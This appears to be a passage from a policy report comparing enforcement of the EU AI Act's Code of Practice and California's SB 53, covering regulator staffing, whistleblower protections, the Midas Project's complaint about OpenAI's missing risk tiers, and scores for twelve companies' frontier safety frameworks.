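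Testing four of the 40 models would take about an eighth of the unit's time. Spot checks are therefore feasible, and they could deter careless testing if companies didn't know which models the AI Office would pick. But Article 92 isn't designed for random inspections. The office can test a model for compliance only after finding the company's documents insufficient. Otherwise, it would have to justify the test as an investigation of an EU-wide risk.

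The AI Office can appoint outside experts to run evaluations, though Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the pool of qualified evaluators is even smaller than the office's own staff. The article notes that the Commission's team for online platforms had a larger staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition cases. It also cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the unit's current size.

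More staff are coming, but perhaps later than the headlines suggested. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) presented the 38 additional people in the July announcement as a new team, but Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed the posts and that they depended on the 2027 budget. The AI Office was separately recruiting about 40 contract staff, with applications due on 8 September, according to the news site Forkast.

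According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office is also responsible for AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts helps the office and, under the Act, can send it a formal alert about a systemic risk. Such an alert is a recognised reason to start an evaluation.

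In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This seems a better target than more staff in general, because an office with 160 lawyers could find every section missing from a Model Report and still not know whether a reported score on a hacking test was right.

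### Tips from outside

With so few inspectors, the AI Office depends on other people to tell it where to look. It has opened three confidential channels:

- **Complaint Tool.** Any person or organisation can report a suspected breach by a provider of AI systems that the office supervises.
- **Downstream channel.** Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report the model's provider.
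- **Whistleblower Tool.** People who work with a provider of AI systems or models can report possible violations.

The first channel is less useful for systemic risk than it sounds, because the Commission's notice describes it as covering AI systems, not models. A user could complain about ChatGPT, but a researcher who thought OpenAI had assessed the underlying model badly would have no dedicated channel. They could still write to the office, which could choose to follow up.

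Downstream companies can complain about technical documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity, as 高 explains. A firm that makes hospital software with Company A's model would notice if the documentation never came. But it wouldn't know whether Company A had skipped a biology test, and it might hesitate to accuse a supplier it depended on. Employees are far more likely to know about a skipped test, so the whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable for the duties in the Code.

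### California's attorney general

Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53. The law allows a penalty when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Members of the public can't sue under it, although employees can sue over retaliation.

The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but SB 53 doesn't let it demand the full assessments, test a model or order a company to withdraw one. The attorney general can use general investigative powers to subpoena documents and can obtain evidence in a lawsuit. These powers are meant for suspected violations, so they can't replace routine supervision, and subpoenaing test records doesn't give the attorney general a team able to rerun the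 tests.

A Californian case is therefore most likely to start with something outsiders can see. In September 2026, one group thought it had found such a case.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as an AI industry watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026, including with the release of GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation relies on OpenAI's own Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company says it will assess each new model in four categories that match the Code's compulsory risks and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each.

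OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards contained no risk tiers and no sections for the four categories. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but said that a company has to follow the rules it has chosen.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law and pointed to the evaluations it had published under its older Preparedness Framework. It said the newer document explains how those existing practices match particular legal requirements.

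This answer is stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI published an assessment of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability and gave it the highest rating in the older framework. A court might accept this as the promised assessment under another name. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so there is no equivalent assessment for a court to accept. Loss of control is also one of SB 53's catastrophic risks, so OpenAI had to publish a summary of any assessment it made under its framework.

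OpenAI could still argue that it assigned the tiers internally and that its framework never promised to publish them. That would answer the charge that it didn't follow its framework, but not the charge that it left the results out of its transparency report. If it never assigned the tiers, the breach of its framework looks fairly clear, and OpenAI would have to argue that the breach was trivial.

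The missing manipulation tier concerns a risk that OpenAI included in its framework although SB 53 didn't require it. The law penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and doesn't limit this to the compulsory topics. If the attorney general applied the penalty to voluntary topics too, companies would have a reason to keep voluntary promises out of their official frameworks.

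As of early December, California does not appear to have responded publicly. The attorney general's office can investigate privately, so its silence doesn't mean it has rejected the complaint. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. If the office won on all three releases and a court counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If the court counted each of the four missing tiers on each release as a separate violation, the maximum would be $12 million, or 0.06% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion.

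The AI Office may already know the answer to the central factual question. As a signatory, OpenAI had to give it a Model Report on GPT-6 Astra explaining why each systemic risk, including loss of control, was acceptable. If the report didn't give a tier, the office could ask for one under Article 91. But the public can't read that report, and an outside group relying only on what the EU makes public would have had much less evidence. The Midas Project could make its accusation because California requires companies to publish the framework itself.

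### Protection for employees who speak up

Both jurisdictions need insiders to report what documents leave out, but California's special protection covers fewer people. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

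At Company A, the person who runs the biology tests would qualify. An engineer on the training team who noticed that managers had cancelled those tests probably wouldn't, and neither would a contractor. The engineer could still rely on California's general labour law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. The gap in protection is therefore widest for dangers that break no law, and there are many of these under SB 53 because the developer writes most of its own rules.

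SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong rights. They can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with power to act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

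The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including former staff, job applicants, contractors and suppliers. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Under the directive, employers must justify any penalty against a whistleblower. It also protects some people who go to the press, for example when the authorities haven't acted in time. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

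Where a researcher works matters more than these differences in wording. The national laws that put the directive into effect mainly protect people who work in the EU, and most researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States. They could use the AI Office's confidential tool, but if their company found out and dismissed them, they would probably have to rely on American law.

### Federal pressure and federal reviews

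California's SB 53 also depends on what the federal government does. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it. Congress may be less willing to do so after November's elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Meanwhile, in May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a task force to test models before release, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, called for a voluntary framework to review the most advanced models and for classified benchmarks to decide which ones it covers (Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*). But ten days later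 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, which described the result as a licensing system in practice. The federal government has delayed models or had them withdrawn, which neither California nor the Commission has yet done, but companies can't look up the standard in a statute, and the public can't check whether officials applied it consistently.

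## Whether the rules change what developers do

A legal duty changes what developers do only if they would otherwise have done less. Most of the largest AI companies had already published safety frameworks and tested their models before the EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so the effect of the rules is the difference between what these companies did before and what they do now. Nearly all the evidence comes from documents the companies wrote about themselves, which show what a company promised more reliably than what it did.

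### What companies had already promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including their frameworks and the model cards that accompany new releases, for passages relevant to each safety measure in the third draft of the Code. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

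This suggests that the drafters mostly asked for things that some companies already claimed to do. It doesn't show that most companies did them, since five out of thirteen, for example, is only 38%. A relevant passage can also be much weaker than the measure. A company's statement that it might consult outside experts, for instance, would be only weak precedent for compulsory outside testing. Stelling and colleagues didn't try to judge whether anyone complied.

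The final Code also differs from the draft they used. Participants could comment on the third draft until 30 March 2025, and the drafters then reorganised its sixteen safety commitments into ten. A precedent for a draft measure is therefore only a rough guide to the measure that replaced it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) used the final text, but only for the measures on governance and reporting. Its November 2025 comparison found no mention of internal or external audit in Meta's and xAI's frameworks, and no oversight body in xAI's. It found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Z.ai did have a written policy of telling a regulator if a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk, whereas OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

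### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded what the companies had promised in twelve frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Firm wording such as "we will" earned a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

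| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
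| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best answer from any of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best answers would have earned 75% and the median was 20%. OpenAI had a strong internal advisory group, G42 of Abu Dhabi promised annual external audits, and Anthropic had an executive in charge of its policy, but no company had all three.

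Several of the weakest areas are ones where the Code makes specific demands.

| Weak area in 2025 | Result | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for unknown kinds of risk | No company above 10% | A search beyond the four compulsory risks, and open-ended testing | No requirement |
| An executive risk officer | Eight of twelve at 0% | Part of the arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient | Describe internal governance |
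| Internal audit | Seven of twelve at 0% | Part of the same arrangement | Describe internal governance |
| Letting outside evaluators publish freely | All twelve at 0% | After release, a company may normally delay publication by 30 business days at most | No requirement |
| Measurable limits on how often safeguards fail | No company above 10% | "Sufficiently robust", with no number | No requirement |
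| Safeguards against loss of control | Median of 6% | The company must find the risk acceptable by its own criteria | Describe its approach |

In the first four rows, the Code requires or strongly favours something most companies hadn't promised. In the last two, it adds little to the guidance companies had already given themselves. Nobody has a proven way to stop a very capable model from evading control, so the drafters could hardly have specified one.

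The study covers only what the frameworks contain, so a company with careful staff but a vague document would score badly. SaferAI, which produced the study, took the criteria from an earlier proposal led by one of its own researchers. It also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scoring rewards firm wording. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, but another ranking the study cites gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check any they disagree with.

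They also found that some companies, including the French developer Mistral AI, had promised a framework in Seoul and never published one. Mistral has signed the Code, so it must give the AI Office a framework if it has a model with systemic risk. SB 53 would require one only if Mistral passed California's higher thresholds for compute and revenue. Mistral is probably the clearest case of the Code requiring a document that a company hadn't produced voluntarily, at least in public.

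### OpenAI before and after

The two laws took effect within five months of each other, and the largest developers have to follow both. The best way to separate their effects is to look for changes that only one requires. For example, only the Code lists harmful manipulation, and only SB 53 uses a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

In April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The framework left other subjects, including nuclear and radiological risks, for further research. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet both laws, has a different list of risks and several new procedures.

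| Passage in the 2026 framework | Likely source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation as a risk category | Code | SB 53 doesn't list it |
| A decision every six months on whether to update reports on its most capable models | Code | The exceptions match the Code's |
| A plan to fix any departures from the framework | Code | OpenAI ties it to the Code by name |
| Oversight by the board of OpenAI Ireland | Code | OpenAI gives it this role "for EU purposes" |
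| Harm that begins at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | SB 53 | The figures come from the statute |
| Publication of material changes within 30 days | SB 53 | The deadline comes from the statute |
| Three risk tiers for loss of control | Both | The definition combines wording from the two |

Some changes have more than one cause, as the last row shows. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes being unable to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is the Code's wording. It also includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which comes from SB 53.

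The new definition of harm may have changed which harms OpenAI writes about without changing any test. OpenAI's older framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new threshold for deaths is at least 40 times lower, if "thousands" means 2,000 or more. But the company still uses the older framework, with its own definitions, alongside the new one. The new document's highest tier for cyber offence also closely resembles the "critical" level in the old one.

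The new category for manipulation is also thin. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but says it is at an early stage with this one. It calls its approach exploratory, describes no tiers, and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. The Code requires tiers for all four compulsory risks. Either the confidential version for the AI Office contains more, or OpenAI isn't yet doing what it committed to. (The lack of public tiers also weakens the part of the Midas Project's complaint that concerns manipulation.)

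OpenAI's language on outside testing is also weaker than the Code's requirement. The company says it "may" seek input from outside experts, which "may include" independent evaluators. That is enough for SB 53, which requires only a description. The Code requires independent evaluations unless an exception applies, so a reader who relied on the public document would underestimate OpenAI's obligations to the AI Office.

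OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, is the company's account of how its practices fit the Code. OpenAI writes that it has strengthened its approach to safety and security in line with the EU framework. Most of its examples, such as testing before release, system cards and a network of outside testers, are older than the Code. The newer ones mainly concern labels for AI-generated media, which fall under a different code, and giving European cyber defenders access to its models, which the Code doesn't require. OpenAI doesn't name a safety test, safeguard or release decision that the Code changed. Its own statement is the only public evidence that its practices, and not just its paperwork, are stronger.

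### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53 (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025)). Anthropic described much of it as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The company's older policy and system cards are public, so outsiders can confirm part of this, but not that its staff always followed the practices described.

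The company instead valued the law because it stopped developers from quietly abandoning such commitments. That seems right for commitments in the legal document, but the law didn't cover Anthropic's promise to pause, which was in the voluntary policy.

Anthropic's December announcement of its compliance framework listed cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its description of the framework also included harmful manipulation. The Code is the most likely cause, since only it requires companies to assess manipulation, but Anthropic doesn't give a reason, and the change could partly come from how it summarised the document.

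Google DeepMind added manipulation earlier, setting critical capability levels for it for the first time in September 2025, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported. Stelling and colleagues found that it was then the only one of the twelve companies they studied to cover all four risks that the Code makes compulsory. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing the update for the company, credited collaboration with outside experts. Google had signed the Code shortly before, so the timing is consistent with the Code having prompted the change, but the company could have been preparing it for months.

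Google DeepMind's next version, in April 2026, adopted a higher security standard that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The Code's security goal covers the same two threats. The company also added earlier warning levels, which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. The framework itself, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), credits only "the broader conversation" on such documents, so the connection to the Code is a guess.

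xAI's framework got weaker. A draft had set specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025, weeks after it announced that it would sign the safety chapter. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing to share its evaluation results. The Code requires measurable tiers, so xAI may have given the AI Office a more precise framework than the one it published. If it didn't, signing had little effect on one of the most important parts of the document.

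A fair test would need a similar company that neither law affects, but there is none among the largest Western developers. Even Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has to comply with the AI Act. All three leading companies' compliance documents now cover manipulation, which is good evidence that the Code influences which risks they write about. There is much less public evidence on whether they test their models better.

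### Would prescription work better?

Supporters of disclosure argue that lawmakers don't yet know enough to set detailed rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues made this case for transparency as a first step, as did John Bailey. Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed to serious harm. They don't recommend either policy.

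Disclosures provide useful evidence only if others can compare them. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. If all twelve companies published documents like that every year for five years, lawmakers still would not know which thresholds worked. The EU gets more detailed evidence, but mostly in confidence. Researchers could score the twelve frameworks only because companies had published them, so advocates of stricter rules depend on publication too.

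Another argument for disclosure is that it costs companies little. Anthropic wants a federal law with lightweight requirements that exempt smaller companies and apply only to established developers of the most capable models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that wants stricter rules, responded to concerns about the burden on companies in March 2025, when the Code was still a draft. It cited an estimate that the systemic-risk provisions covered about 25 models, and said that testing, monitoring and transparency would take a small fraction of the computing power needed to train one.

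The size of that fraction depends on the company. If Company A's training run cost €150 million and Company B used 7.5 times less compute, Company B's run would have cost €20 million at the same prices. If each had to buy four outside evaluations at €400,000 each, the €1.6 million total would be about 1% of Company A's training cost and 8% of Company B's. This leaves out delay, which could cost either company more than the fees if a rival released its model first. The Ada Lovelace Institute's reply is therefore convincing for Google but less so for a small developer. The Code's exemptions for similarly safe models and its help for smaller companies reduce this difference but don't remove it.

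### Rules that go out of date

The most common objection to prescriptive rules is that they make companies keep using poor methods. Anthropic wants transparency rules that don't "lock in specific technical approaches", because those approaches may not make sense later. *From Code to Compliance*, by the Berlin think tank interface, also describes the opposite risk, that overly vague rules leave companies unsure what to do.

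The Code addresses both through its "state of the art" standard, under which a company that used an outdated test would break the commitment even though nobody had amended the text. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and also signed the Code. It has described the Code as an example of flexible safety standards, so it evidently doesn't regard the Code as the kind of rigid rule it opposes.

The Code doesn't set out how the standard would change. In their memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Eder and colleagues suggest that the AI Office look for gaps in current methods and let anyone, including academics and civil society groups, submit a better one. Support for a new method could come from peer review, independent reproduction or structured expert judgement.

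Eder and colleagues think the precautionary principle could justify a more burdensome method when a risk is uncertain or unusually high. A company could keep part of a method secret if publishing it would create a security problem, and the AI Office would open a secure channel for such evidence.

It matters who decides what counts as the state of the art. Across the twelve frameworks, that standard would correspond to a score of 18% if it meant whatever a typical company did, and 54% if a regulator could expect each company to adopt any practice that a peer had already adopted. The Code's definition goes beyond accepted best practice, so even 54% might be too low in areas where researchers have better methods than any company uses. But a practice that suits Google may be too expensive for Company B, and a company might not know that the standard had changed until the AI Office objected. A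 fixed requirement, even a slightly outdated one, could be easier for a company to follow when planning a release.

The Code also sets some fixed numbers that will become outdated, such as 20 business days for testing. That may be plenty of time to run a set of hacking puzzles but far too little to test a model that works on one task for weeks. The drafters limited the problem by describing the figure as appropriate for most cases.

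A fixed baseline can also reveal gradual increases in risk that a company could miss by comparing each model only with the one before. OpenAI, for example, judges whether a model helps novices create biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Several companies measure risk partly against their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

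### Honest descriptions of weak practice

The main argument for prescription is that a careless developer can comply with a disclosure law by accurately describing its carelessness. The Canadian company Cohere, which scored 8%, disclosed that it left out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, because it said studies of them weren't mature enough.

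Cohere's reasoning has some basis, since the evidence on these risks is thin. If Cohere were large enough for SB 53 to require a framework, it could publish the same reasoning and try to argue that the risks weren't "foreseeable and material". The Code, which Cohere has signed, would instead require it to assess nuclear risks and loss of control for any model in the systemic-risk class, however immature the studies were.

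Siméon Campos of SaferAI, who co-wrote both studies led by Stelling, makes this part of his case for the Code as a global standard. In *The EU Code of Practice*, he stresses that companies can't negotiate their way out of the four compulsory risks and calls the Code's lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies some of the best he has seen.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that publishing a weak framework has consequences because customers, journalists and potential employees can read it. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. One company's promise also makes it harder for others to call the same promise impractical. These pressures probably work best on companies that care about being seen as responsible. They did not get Mistral to publish the framework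 it had promised in Seoul, or stop xAI from removing its thresholds.

Under SB 53, a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will stop training if the model passes this threshold" breaks its commitment if it continues, but continuing would almost never violate "we may consider stopping." Stelling and colleagues found such discretionary language throughout the frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and they acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability. The Code leaves less room for this language, since a company's framework must be state-of-the-art and the AI Office can object to the wording itself.

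It isn't yet clear whether SB 53 has made companies more cautious about what they promise. OpenAI's use of "may" when discussing outside evaluators could reflect such caution or just ordinary legal drafting. Stelling and colleagues kept their scoring method fixed so they could track changes over time. Applying it to the frameworks companies have published since January 2026 could show whether promises have become firmer or vaguer. The scoring would need to cover voluntary policies as well as compliance documents, because a company can move a promise from one to the other without giving it up.
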